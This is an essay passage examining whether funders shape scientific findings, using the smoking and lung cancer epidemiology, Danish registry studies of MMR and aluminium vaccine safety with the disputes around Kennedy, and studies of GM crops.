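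The most important of these is now a suit that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, filed in 2018 against ExxonMobil and Suncor, another oil company. Colorado's highest court let it proceed, and the US Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear the companies' appeal. The companies argue that emissions are a national issue that state law cannot govern, and the Trump administration supports the companies (Fortune (2026)). The Court also asked both sides to address whether it has jurisdiction at this stage, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which backs the companies.

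The justices heard the case on October 5, 2026, without Samuel Alito, who had recused himself. Drugmand (2026) reported in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that some of them seemed sceptical of the companies' broader constitutional arguments. Their ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar suits continue, Kusnetz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*. The question before them is whether state law can apply to such claims at all. If the companies win, Boulder may never get to put Exxon's files before a jury. The city and county will still have to prove their case if the companies lose.

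## How independent studies settled smoking and lung cancer

The tobacco company chemists who privately accepted that smoking caused lung cancer had mostly read other people's studies. A critic can follow the money behind those studies too, since governments and a cancer charity paid for most of them, and Adolf Hitler's office gave money to the institute that produced one of the earliest.

Researchers took up the question because lung cancer, once rare, was killing far more people. Recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought they had simply become better at diagnosing it. Those who believed the rise was real mainly suspected tobacco or air pollution from car exhaust, tarred roads and coal smoke.

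### The German studies

A case-control study compares the past habits of people who have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who don't (the controls). In 1939 the German physician Franz Hermann Müller compared 86 men with lung cancer and 86 healthy men of the same ages. Only 3 of the patients were non-smokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men, which gives an odds ratio of about 5.4. Stellman (2012), in *On Being First in Epidemiology*, thinks Müller's study mattered much less for public health than the studies that followed in 1950.

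The pathologists Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger published a second study in 1943. They sent questionnaires to the families of people who had died of cancer and to living men in their fifties. Heavy smokers had a 16 times higher risk of lung cancer, according to the University of Bristol's *Nazi Research* (2001). Schairer and Schöniger found no such link with stomach cancer and called their conclusion "only likely," as the Financial Times' *Science in the shadow of the Third Reich* recounts. One weakness was that relatives answered for the dead, while the living men answered for themselves.

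Their money came from an institute for research on tobacco hazards in Jena, which opened in 1941 with 100,000 Reichsmarks from Hitler's office. Its head, Karl Astel, was an SS officer deeply involved in the murder of disabled people. *The Campaign Against Tobacco* describes the institute's rule that scientists had to be free of tobacco addiction to be impartial. The institute would have welcomed a finding against cigarettes, true or not. The Nazi state as a whole had mixed interests. *Tobacco policies in Nazi Germany* (Bachinger, McKee and Gilmore) reports that tobacco taxes brought in about a twelfth of the state's income in 1941, and that Goebbels blocked a national media campaign against smoking.

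It was reasonable in 1943 to give this study little weight until someone else repeated it. But after the war West German researchers lost interest in the subject, partly because the Nazis had campaigned against smoking, and nobody there followed up the study with a better one. The historian Robert Proctor has speculated that this reaction against the Nazi campaign delayed effective tobacco policy in Germany by several decades.

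### Hospital patients in America and Britain

In 1950, Ernst Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a chest surgeon, published a much larger American study, supported by the American Cancer Society. Only 1.3% of 605 men with the most common types of lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other male hospital patients after adjusting for age. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 13 times as high among the men with lung cancer. Graham, a smoker himself, quit in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

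A few months later, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported similar results from 20 London hospitals. Doll and Hill had planned the study in 1947 to test air pollution as well as smoking. Four hospital social workers interviewed 709 patients with lung cancer and 709 with other diseases, matched by sex, age group and, in nearly all cases, hospital.

| Men | Smokers | Non-smokers |
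|---|---|---|
| With lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| With other diseases | 622 | 27 |

The odds ratio is

$$\frac{647/2}{622/27} \approx 14.$$

This ratio is less certain than it looks because it depends on only two men, the non-smokers among the lung cancer patients. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 59, and three more non-smokers in that group would have brought it below 6. A separate team across the Atlantic had just found a ratio of about 13, and that agreement is more convincing than the number alone.

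The comparison by amount smoked doesn't depend on those two men. Among the male smokers, 26% of the lung cancer patients had smoked the equivalent of at least 25 cigarettes a day, against 13.5% of the others. Doll and Hill also roughly estimated that, if the risk for non-smokers was 1, it was 6 for people who smoked about 3 cigarettes a day, 19 for 10 a day, 26 for 20, 49 for 35 and 65 for 60. They called the assumptions behind these figures "admittedly speculative." This steady rise, called a dose-response pattern, is what one would expect if the smoke itself did the damage.

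The almoners nearly always knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this bias because 209 patients whom the almoners believed to have lung cancer were later found not to have it. If the almoners had exaggerated smoking among supposed lung cancer patients, they should have recorded many of these 209 as heavy smokers. Only 16 of them, about 8%, smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 25% of the patients who did have lung cancer. After Doll and Hill allowed for sex and age, the misdiagnosed patients' smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

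Lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than the controls to say that they inhaled (62% against 67%), the opposite of what would be expected if smoking caused the disease. Doll and Hill reported this result, called it anomalous and said that they couldn't explain it. Critics later emphasized it.

The Medical Research Council, a British government body, had started the work and employed Doll. It had an interest in explaining the lung cancer deaths, but the government also depended on tobacco duty. In 1947 the government had raised the duty so steeply that many smokers cut down, at least for a while. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that about 80% of British men smoked in 1950. British tobacco companies gave the council £250,000 for research in 1954. Three years later the council announced that the most reasonable interpretation of the evidence was that smoking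 caused lung cancer.

Scientists didn't rush to agree. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) reports that Doll recalled a "great reluctance" among cancer researchers and doctors to accept the conclusions. If money for cancer research had been enough to create a consensus, it should have come more easily.

### Asking before anyone fell ill

Case-control studies share some weaknesses. Sick people may remember their habits differently than healthy people do, and hospital patients may not resemble the public. Twenty more studies of the same kind could therefore have the same biases.

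A cohort study avoids the first problem by recording people's habits and then following their health. In the early 1950s Doll and Hill, again backed by the Medical Research Council, sent a questionnaire to Britain's doctors and got 40,701 usable replies. Among the men aged 35 or over, 1,714 died in the first four and a half years, 84 of them from lung cancer.

| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Relative to non-smokers |
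|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 |
| Light | 47 | 7 |
| Moderate | 86 | 12 |
| Heavy | 166 | 24 |

At the American Cancer Society, E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 American men for 44 months. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of men who had never smoked. A cancer charity can raise more money when people are worried about cancer, so the society had some financial interest in alarming findings. But it could also have raised money by blaming car exhaust instead, and many of its donors smoked.

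Cohort studies have a selection problem of their own, because people who are already ill may not return the questionnaire. If ill non-smokers failed to return it more often than ill smokers, the non-smokers in the study would look healthier than non-smokers in general. This distortion should fade as the people who were ill at the start die. The British researchers followed the doctors in their study for fifty years, and the smokers' excess of lung cancer persisted.

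The Dutch physician Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, raised doubts about both designs. He thought nobody would ever have mathematical proof that smoking was the cause. But he noted that every attempt to clear smoking had failed, and that the longer this went on, the less likely it was that some unknown factor was the main cause.

### Fisher's gene

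In 1950 Doll and Hill wrote that they could not think of any common cause that would lead someone to smoke and also to develop lung cancer 20 to 50 years later. In the late 1950s R. A. Fisher, an important geneticist who had also invented much of modern statistics, suggested that a gene might be such a cause. If it made people want to smoke and also made them prone to lung cancer, cigarettes could be harmless. He pointed out that identical twins were more alike in their smoking habits than fraternal twins, so genes probably did have some influence on who smoked.

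Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, which represented British cigarette companies. These are good reasons to check his argument carefully, but they don't refute it. His objection was serious, because both designs only observed people who had chosen whether to smoke, and researchers couldn't randomly assign teenagers to smoke for forty years.

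Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, answered him in 1959 with five colleagues, including Hammond and Wynder. (Their paper was reprinted as Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (2009), *Smoking and lung cancer*.) They asked how common such a gene would have to be.

Suppose smoking does nothing, and people with the gene are $b$ times as likely as others to get lung cancer. Let $p_S$ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and $p_N$ the share of non-smokers who do. The relative risk that researchers would see for smokers is then

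$$RR = \frac{1 + (b-1)\,p_S}{1 + (b-1)\,p_N}.$$

If the gene is commoner among smokers, this ratio grows as the gene becomes more dangerous. With a very large $b$ the 1s hardly matter, and the ratio gets close to $p_S/p_N$, but it can never pass it. So

$$\frac{p_S}{p_N} > RR.$$

To explain a ninefold risk, the gene would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, so fewer than one non-smoker in nine could carry it, even if every smoker did. The gene would also have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least nine. A gene that only tripled the risk could produce a relative risk of at most 3, even if every smoker had it and no non-smoker did.

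The genetic explanation is even harder to sustain in less extreme cases. If the gene raised the risk twentyfold and 2% of non-smokers carried it, about 60% of smokers would need to carry it, thirty times the share among non-smokers. Among the British doctors, the gene would have to be at least 24 times as common in heavy smokers as in non-smokers. It would also have to become steadily more common from light to moderate to heavy smokers.

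The same limit applies to a combination of hidden factors, since some combination would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, calls the 1959 paper a "deathblow" to Fisher's hypothesis. The inequality establishes how strong the effects of any proposed gene must be, but it can't show that no such gene exists. Cornfield and his colleagues noted that nobody had found or even suggested a factor that strong.

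In 2008 several teams of geneticists linked variants on chromosome 15 to both heavier smoking and lung cancer. Each copy of a variant raises the odds of lung cancer by roughly 30%. Fisher was right that genes can affect both, but these variants are far too weak, by Cornfield's inequality, to explain a ninefold risk.

### Time, quitting and twins

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes Fisher's defeat mainly to a simpler argument. Lung cancer had become many times more common within a few decades, and a population's genes can't change that fast. Fisher's defenders could reply that something else, such as car exhaust, had caused the rise, and that smokers were genetically more sensitive to it. But they would then need both the gene and the other cause, and they would have to explain why that cause affected men so much more than women who breathed the same air.

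A few scientists remained unconvinced for a long time. Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, objected that recorded lung cancer deaths had risen at about the same time in both sexes, although British women took up cigarettes some 30 years after men. Better diagnosis could produce that pattern, and Doll and Hill had accepted that it explained part of the rise. But better diagnosis doesn't explain why lung cancer rates differed so much between smokers and non-smokers whose doctors used the same methods in the same years.

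The evidence on quitting is also hard to explain by Fisher's gene, since people keep their genes when they stop smoking. In *Smoking and lung cancer with special regard to type of smoking* (1986), Damber and Larsson studied 579 men with lung cancer in northern Sweden and found that the relative risk among former smokers fell gradually from about five years after they stopped. Even if people who quit are less likely to carry the gene, it could explain this gradual fall only if men who had quit long ago carried it less often than men who had quit recently.

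The cleanest test compares identical twins of whom only one smokes. Because they share their genes, the smoker should have no extra risk if Fisher was right. Researchers published such a study in 1996 and found more lung cancer among the smoking twins. The study came much too late to affect the debate. Such evidence builds up slowly because these pairs are uncommon and few of them develop the disease.

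If inherited susceptibility were the main cause of lung cancer, identical twins should both get it much more often than fraternal twins. *Systematic review of the relationship between family history and lung cancer risk* describes two large twin studies that tested this. One followed almost 16,000 pairs of American male twins who had served in the Second World War. Both twins died of lung cancer about 3 times as often as chance would predict among identical pairs, and about 4 times as often among fraternal pairs. The other combined Swedish, Danish and Finnish records. Where at least one man in a pair had lung cancer, both had it in 11% of identical pairs and 10% of fraternal pairs. The extra genes that identical twins share therefore seem to explain hardly any of the tendency for twins to share the disease. Twins also tend to share habits, including smoking.

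The wartime registry's estimates are imprecise, and neither study can exclude a modest genetic effect. But they would probably have detected a genetic effect large enough to explain the lung cancer risk attributed to smoking.

### The 1964 committee

By the early 1960s, American health organisations wanted the government to act. The Kennedy administration was reluctant, and Surgeon General Luther Terry decided to have a committee review all the evidence first. Some campaigners saw this as another delay.

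*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) describes how Surgeon General Luther Terry's office chose the members of his advisory committee on smoking and health. The office listed about 150 doctors and scientists who had never taken a public position on the subject. It then let medical associations, health charities and government agencies strike off anyone for any reason. The Tobacco Institute, the cigarette companies' trade association, could do the same. The office chose the ten members from the names that remained, so the industry couldn't easily complain that the government had packed the committee.

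The rule excluded Hammond, Wynder and everyone else who had argued about the studies in public, and only one of the ten members was an epidemiologist. The committee met in secret and left no formal minutes, so historians can't check how its members reached agreement, though no member issued a minority report.

The committee considered two dozen case-control studies of lung cancer, and all had found a link with smoking. So had all seven cohort studies, in which smokers died of lung cancer at 4.9 to 20.2 times the rate of non-smokers, or 10.8 times when the studies were combined. In almost every study with suitable data, the risk rose with the number of cigarettes and with inhaling, which contradicted the odd result from London in 1950. Pathologists who did not know which of 402 men had smoked also found more abnormal cells in the smokers' lungs.

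The animal research was the weakest part of the evidence. Experimenters had put tobacco smoke or its condensates into animals' lungs without causing lung tumours, except possibly in dogs. The committee could not have concluded from this evidence alone that cigarettes cause lung cancer.

By then the research had come from countries with very different governments. In *Smoking and Cancer in Poland*, Staszewski (1960) studied patients at a state cancer institute in communist Poland, where the state also owned the tobacco industry. He argued that the same connection could not be an accident if researchers kept finding it in different countries and environments. Such agreement is also hard to explain by funding. The Jena institute wanted tobacco condemned, but Britain and Poland earned revenue from it, and the US government, which paid for a large cohort study of veterans, also supported tobacco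 farmers' prices. The researchers could still have shared a bias, but it could not have come from a shared funder.

The Surgeon General's report came out on January 11, 1964. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* quotes its conclusion that smoking was "causally related to lung cancer in men" and far outweighed all other factors. The committee added that the evidence on women, though thinner, pointed the same way.

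The committee did not blame smoking for every cancer it considered. In the cohort studies combined, smokers died of cancer of the oesophagus at 3.4 times the rate of non-smokers, and of bladder cancer at 1.9 times the rate, but the committee decided that neither was enough to establish a cause. After more studies, a 1982 Surgeon General's report accepted the link with cancer of the oesophagus, but still not the one with bladder cancer. Researchers have since clearly linked both diseases to smoking, so in these two cases the committee's caution favoured the tobacco companies.

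## National health registries and vaccine safety

Vaccine safety research has a less varied set of funders than research on smoking and lung cancer, whose funders wanted different answers. Vaccine makers pay for most of the trials that regulators require before approving a vaccine, and the health agencies that recommend the vaccine pay for much of the research into its side effects. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who campaigned against vaccines for years before becoming US health secretary in 2025, argues that these funders have hidden serious harm.

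Both kinds of funder have a motive to find vaccines safe, since a company sells the product and an agency that has urged millions of parents to vaccinate would be embarrassed to find that it was wrong. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a study of twelve children that started the scare about autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. *Vaccine Myth-Buster* recounts that he also had a conflict of interest, having received money from an attorney's office with connections to children in the study. The journal later retracted the paper. Comparing conflicts of interest can't show whether vaccines cause autism, so data that funders had little chance to shape would be more useful.

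### How a registry study works

A registry study uses a country's routine health records to follow nearly everyone in a group. Denmark gives every newborn and new resident a personal number, which appears in all its national registers. To study a vaccine, researchers can:

1. list every child born in certain years;
2. look up when each child had the vaccine, from family doctors' reports to the health board;
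3. look up which children later received a diagnosis, and when;
4. add information such as birth weight and the mother's education;
5. count each child's time before the vaccine as unvaccinated and the time after it as vaccinated, then compare the rates of diagnosis.

The vaccination records are nearly complete because the state pays doctors for a vaccination only after they report it. Only child psychiatrists can enter an autism diagnosis.

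In most studies, researchers choose which clinics to approach and which volunteers to accept, and some participants drop out. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could influence the result at each of these points. In a registry study, everyone is already in the data, and doctors made the records for other purposes. The researcher still chooses the birth years, the diagnoses to count and the statistical adjustments, and can decide not to publish.

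An unpublished American comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated children at Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Michigan, had less complete follow-up. Critics of vaccines cite it as evidence that unvaccinated children are healthier. Henry Ford said its reviewers had found that the unvaccinated children stopped seeing doctors at a younger age, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays the claims of the pro-vaccine group Voices for Vaccines. A child who leaves a clinic at two can't be diagnosed there at four, so the clinic's records would show the child as healthy even if an illness developed later.

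### Autism after the MMR vaccine

*A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Madsen, Hviid and colleagues, 2002) followed all 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998. By the end of 1999, 82% had received the MMR vaccine and 316 had been diagnosed with autistic disorder.

| | Child-years of follow-up | Diagnoses of autistic disorder | Diagnoses per 100,000 child-years |
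|---|---|---|---|
| After the vaccine | 1,647,504 | 263 | 16.0 |
| Without the vaccine | 482,360 | 53 | 11.0 |

The vaccinated rate is 45% higher in these raw figures. But Danish children normally get the vaccine at 15 months, so much of the unvaccinated time comes from toddlers, and doctors rarely diagnose autism that early. When Madsen and colleagues compared children of the same age and adjusted for other differences, the relative risk was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.24.

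Adjusting for age is hard to object to, even though it lowered the estimate from 1.45 to 0.92, because without it the study would be comparing one-year-olds with schoolchildren. Adjusting for other factors, such as birth weight and the mother's education, did not change the estimate. The researchers also found no cluster of diagnoses at any time after vaccination. A specialist reviewed the files of 40 of the autistic children and confirmed the diagnosis in 37.

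The first study's confidence interval did not rule out a 24% increase in risk. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, by Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019), covered 657,461 children born from 1999 to 2010. By August 2013, 6,517 of them had a diagnosis on the autism spectrum, about nine times as many as the 738 in the first study (316 with autistic disorder and 422 with other autism-spectrum disorders). Physician's Weekly gives the hazard ratio for vaccinated children as 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02.

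The upper limit of 1.02 means that a 2% increase is about the largest that fits the data. Autism diagnoses occurred at a rate of 129.7 per 100,000 child-years, so the extra cases would come to about

$$129.7 \times (1.02 - 1) \approx 2.6 \text{ per 100,000 child-years}.$$

Over ten years, that would be 26 extra diagnoses among 100,000 children, beyond the roughly 1,300 expected anyway. The same calculation at the lower limit gives about 19 fewer diagnoses per 100,000 child-years.

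These limits allow only for chance. There is no good reason to think the MMR vaccine prevents autism, so an estimate below 1 may be partly due to bias. Some parents, for instance, may have put off vaccinating a child who was already developing unusually. If the vaccine has no effect and bias alone lowered the estimate to 0.93, correcting for it would raise the upper limit to 1.02/0.93, or about 1.10. That would allow about 13 extra cases per 100,000 child-years instead of 2.6.

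Even this larger figure could not explain the rise in autism. Denmark introduced the MMR vaccine in 1987. Recorded autism among Danish children aged five to nine rose from under 2 per 10,000 in the early 1990s to over 10 per 10,000 in 2000, partly under new diagnostic rules.

### Aluminium and fifty conditions

Many childhood vaccines, though not MMR, contain aluminium salts to strengthen the immune response. In July 2025 Niklas Andersson, Hviid and colleagues at Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's public institute for infectious diseases, published a study of aluminium from vaccines in 1,224,176 Danish children. They looked at 50 conditions: 36 autoimmune, 9 allergic and 5 neurodevelopmental.

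Almost every Danish child gets some of these vaccines. But the products changed over the years, so children received different total amounts of aluminium by the age of two, and the researchers could estimate how the risk of each condition varied with the dose. They found no increase in risk with higher doses for any of the 50 conditions. For autism, the hazard ratio was 0.93 for each extra milligram, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.97.

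That interval more likely reflects a small leftover bias, which could hide a small harm, than a protective effect of aluminium against autism. The absence of false alarms is also slightly lucky. Even if aluminium had no effect on anything, each of the 50 conditions would have a 2.5% chance of producing an interval entirely above 1, so about 72% of studies like this would have at least one such result, assuming that the conditions are independent.

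In 2022 researchers funded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that American children who had received more aluminium from vaccines were more likely to have persistent asthma. The CDC recommends those vaccines, so it had paid for a finding against its own interest. That finding was one reason for the Danish study, which did not find the same pattern. *Update on Selected Adverse Events of Concern Following Immunization* reports that studies in Britain, Sweden and Australia found no link between whooping cough vaccines and wheezing.

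### Evidence from outside Denmark

Hviid worked on all three Danish studies, and they used the same national registers, so they provide weaker evidence than three independent studies would. Pooling studies doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Further Evidence of MMR Vaccine Safety* (2019), the editorial that accompanied the 2019 study, cites an earlier analysis of vaccines and autism with cohorts totalling 1,256,407 children. About 80% of those children came from two Danish cohorts with overlapping birth years, so the total counts many of them twice.

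A Canadian review has a similar limitation. *Aluminium adjuvants in vaccines and potential health effects* (Doyon-Plourde, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 studies and found no evidence that aluminium in vaccines causes serious or long-term illness. The review had a different funder, the Public Health Agency of Canada, but the only cohort study of autism it included was the Danish one. It also included two studies that had found more autism in times and places with more aluminium in the vaccine schedule. Doyon-Plourde and colleagues gave these very little weight because they compared whole populations and could not account for changes in how doctors diagnose autism.

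Better independent evidence came from a laboratory test of Wakefield's theory that measles virus from the vaccine lodges in the gut and leads to autism. In 2002, a Dublin laboratory working with Wakefield reported measles virus in the intestines of 75 of 91 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, and in only 5 of 70 other children. Hornig, Briese and colleagues (2008), in *Lack of Association between Measles Virus Vaccine and Autism with Enteropathy*, repeated the test on 25 children with autism and bowel problems and 13 with bowel problems alone. Three laboratories, including the one in Dublin, analysed the samples without knowing which child they came from. The laboratories found the virus in one child from each group.

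American government agencies paid for this study, so its funders were not neutral either. But the Dublin scientists had a reason to want their earlier result confirmed, and they co-authored a paper that contradicted it. Researchers who vaccinated young macaques, partly with money from a group critical of vaccines, also found no sign of autism.

### Objections to the Danish studies

Statens Serum Institut advises the Danish government on vaccination, and it made vaccines until the state sold that business in 2017. It made vaccines containing aluminium but not the MMR vaccine that Hviid studied, so the conflict is more serious for the 2025 study. The CDC's immunisation programme, which promotes vaccines, helped pay for the 2002 study, as did a Danish research foundation and an autism charity.

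Cases where a vaccine proved harmful help show how much such conflicts matter. After the 2009 flu pandemic, Finland's public health institute studied its own records for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. The institute had supported the vaccination campaign, but it reported that vaccinated children and teenagers had developed narcolepsy at about 13 times the rate of unvaccinated ones. This shows that registers can reveal a rare harm and that a body with a stake in the vaccine may publish it, though it doesn't prove that the Danish institute would do the same.

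Critics also point to Poul Thorsen, a Danish researcher whom American prosecutors charged in 2011 with stealing more than $1 million in CDC grant money. Thorsen was the sixth of eight authors on the 2002 paper. The alleged theft began in 2004 and involved false invoices rather than false data. The conclusion also doesn't depend on the 2002 paper, because the 2019 study, which did not have Thorsen as an author, had far more cases and reached almost the same estimate.

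A more scientific objection is that vaccines might harm a small group of susceptible children. An average over the whole population could hide this. If a share $f$ of children are susceptible, have the same risk as others to begin with, and have that risk multiplied by $k$ after vaccination, the overall ratio is

$$1 + f(k - 1).$$

If the vaccine tripled the risk of autism in one child in a hundred and had no effect on the rest, the overall ratio would be 1.02, the upper limit of the 2019 study. Madsen and colleagues argued that their overall estimate of below 1 gave no support to the existence of a vulnerable group, but an average can't exclude a group this small. It still limits the total harm. Unless the vaccine also prevents autism in other children, there can't be many more than 2.6 extra cases per 100,000 child-years, or about 13 with the allowance for bias, however those cases are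 distributed.

Researchers have also studied children who seem more likely to be susceptible. 2 Minute Medicine's *Danish study finds no association between MMR vaccine and autism* (2019) reports that Hviid and colleagues found no added risk among children with autistic siblings or other risk factors for autism. In 2015, researchers with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used insurance records to study about 2,000 American children with an autistic older sibling and also found no added risk.

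Few children in these studies were wholly unvaccinated. About 95% of the children in the 2019 study had the MMR vaccine. Over 30,000 didn't, but most of them had other vaccines, so the study can test the MMR vaccine but not the whole childhood schedule. Only about 1% of the children in the aluminium study had received no aluminium from vaccines, so it mainly compared higher doses with lower ones. This works well if more aluminium does more harm, but it would miss harm caused entirely by the first dose. And because American children have usually received more aluminium than Danish ones, the study provides less evidence about the highest American doses. A comparison with wholly unvaccinated children would answer some of these questions, but families who refuse every vaccine also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

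The fairest complaint about the Danish studies seems to be that outsiders can't easily check them. Danish privacy law forbids the researchers from publishing the children's records. Scientists can apply to use the same registers through an approved Danish institution, so a sceptical team could repeat the analysis with a Danish partner. That is much harder than checking Supran and colleagues' scores for Exxon's forecasts, which anyone can download.

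### The retraction demand

In an opinion article on August 1, 2025, Kennedy called the aluminium study a propaganda stunt by the pharmaceutical industry and demanded that the *Annals of Internal Medicine* retract it. The Danish government had paid for the study, according to Medical Brief's *Medical journal rejects Kennedy's call for retraction of vaccine study*.

Kennedy also raised specific objections, including the shortage of unvaccinated children. He claimed that the study's supplementary data showed "calamitous evidence of harm", and pointed to a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome in one analysis of children born from 2007 onwards. *RFK Jr. Cherry-Picks and Misuses Data on Aluminum-Containing Vaccines* (2025), by FactCheck.org, concluded that he had misrepresented the findings. Splitting 50 conditions by birth year and dose produces hundreds of comparisons. Several will look alarming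 by chance, but a real effect should show up again in other children.

Christine Laine, the journal's editor, refused. She replied on the study's web page on August 11 that only serious errors or misconduct justify a retraction, according to Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., Demanded a Vaccine Study Be Retracted*. The study is still in the journal. The following June, Kennedy asked another journal to explain why it had retracted an article critical of vaccines, according to Techdirt's *RFK Jr. Insists Scientific Journal Explain Retraction Of Anti-Vaxx Article He Liked* (2026).

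### The CDC's new answer

For years the CDC's website said that studies had found "no link" between vaccines and autism. In November 2025 the agency, which Kennedy oversees, rewrote the page to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The change stunned the agency's scientists, according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed up with an asterisk because Kennedy had promised Senator Bill Cassidy that it would remain.

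No study can rule out every possible harm, so the new sentence would be true of any vaccine or food. Studies can show how large any harm could be, and for the MMR vaccine they show it would be very small. The CDC's argument was stronger for infant vaccines, whose possible link to autism had been studied less. But the Danish study had just covered the many infant vaccines that contain aluminium.

The lawyer Aaron Siri still argues that the CDC couldn't name studies showing that vaccines do not cause autism in response to a freedom of information request. The law professor Dorit Reiss replied that such requests cover an agency's own files, not published research, as Newsroom America reported in November 2026.

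The rewritten page was still up in July 2026, when a forum post, *CDC Website Updated with Vaccines-Autism Claim* (2026), quoted it. The administration had also cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children, using Denmark's schedule as its model. A federal court blocked the changes in March, and the government appealed. On August 10 President Trump signed an order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. In September a judge allowed a group of states to continue their own lawsuit over the cuts, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

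The follow-the-money critique now applies to the American government in the opposite direction. Its health department is spending millions of dollars on a search for the causes of autism, and Kennedy, the health secretary, expects vaccines to be among them. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that by August 2026, after more than a year, the department had missed its own deadline and produced no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. The lack of results is weak evidence that no link exists, because the project is secret and may just be slow. If the department eventually publishes a study that finds no link, that will be a finding against its interest.

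*RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records* (Seitz and Tahir, 2026) reports that Kennedy also wants to pool millions of Americans' medical records through the state organisations that help hospitals share them. This would give the United States something closer to Denmark's registers, but Americans often change insurers and doctors, and the resulting gaps in their records could cause the same problem as at Henry Ford. In October the NIH's planned clinic for vaccine injuries became the "Vaccinology and Immunology Center". *RFK Jr. is definitely coming for your vaccines (part 13)* (Gorski, 2026) predicts that it will produce evidence to justify eliminating vaccines. The centre's results will deserve the same checks as the Danish ones, starting with whether other researchers can find the same harm in records that Kennedy's department does not control.

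## Publicly funded feeding trials of genetically modified crops

Seed companies run or pay for most of the safety studies that regulators read before approving a genetically modified (GM) crop, as vaccine makers do for vaccine trials. Farmers planted almost 190 million hectares of these crops in 2017, so a bad result could cost the companies a great deal. Critics say the companies have in effect bought the widely accepted conclusion that approved GM crops are as safe to eat as ordinary ones.

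This charge has some factual basis. *Strategic science translation in emerging science* cites a review of feeding studies on herbicide-resistant soybeans, which found that companies had conducted or funded most of the studies. In many of them, the animals ate unsprayed soybeans, although farmers grow such crops so that they can spray them with the herbicide. Companies have also used seed licences to stop outsiders from studying their seed without permission.

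### Employers, funders and favourable results

Two teams have sorted GM crop studies by their ties to industry. In *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, Diels, Cunha and colleagues examined 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of GM food and feed. They separated financial ties, where a company with a stake in the result paid for the work, from professional ties, where such a company employed at least one author.

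| | Favourable to the crop | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Company employee among the authors | 41 | 0 |
| No company employee | 39 | 12 |
| Company funding | 5 | 1 |
| No company funding | 29 | 8 |
| Neither kind of tie | 27 | 8 |

Authors' employment predicted an article's conclusion, but its funding didn't. The funding result means little, because Diels and colleagues could identify only six articles with a financial tie, and about half of the 94 articles named no funder. The articles with neither kind of tie matter more for the charge that funding made the consensus, and 77% of those 35 still favoured the crop. Not every "unfavourable" article reported harm, since the category included crops that had failed to deliver a promised nutritional benefit.

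*Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies* (Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet, 2016) covered a much larger sample of 672 papers on how well, and for how long, crops that make their own insecticide control pests. Among the papers whose ties the team could determine, 54% of those with company ties suited the companies (123 of 229), compared with 36% of those without (126 of 350).

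Choice of topic explained part of this gap. About half the papers with ties were about whether the crops control pests, which they usually do. Among papers without ties, 70% were about how long the control would last before the insects became resistant, and those results were less favourable. But papers with ties were also more favourable within each topic. Guillemaud and colleagues estimated that this accounted for about 12 percentage points of the gap and topic choice for about 7. The companies may have influenced conclusions, tested better crops, or asked to have their names left off disappointing papers. The analysis did not cover whether the crops are safe to eat.

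*Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects* cites an earlier count by Miguel Sánchez, which found no financial or professional ties to companies in at least 406 of 698 reports on the safety of GM food and feed. Sánchez had a conflict of interest himself, because he worked for ChileBio, an association that seed companies fund.

### Séralini's rats

The best-known evidence against GM food came from Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* recounts that his group first re-analysed Monsanto's 90-day rat studies and reported signs of liver and kidney damage, a finding the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) did not accept. In September 2012 the group published a two-year study of NK603, a Monsanto maize that survives the weedkiller Roundup. They reported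 earlier deaths and more tumours, and photographs of rats with enormous growths appeared around the world. Nicole's *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings* (2012) reports that journalists who wanted to see the paper early had to agree not to contact third parties about it.

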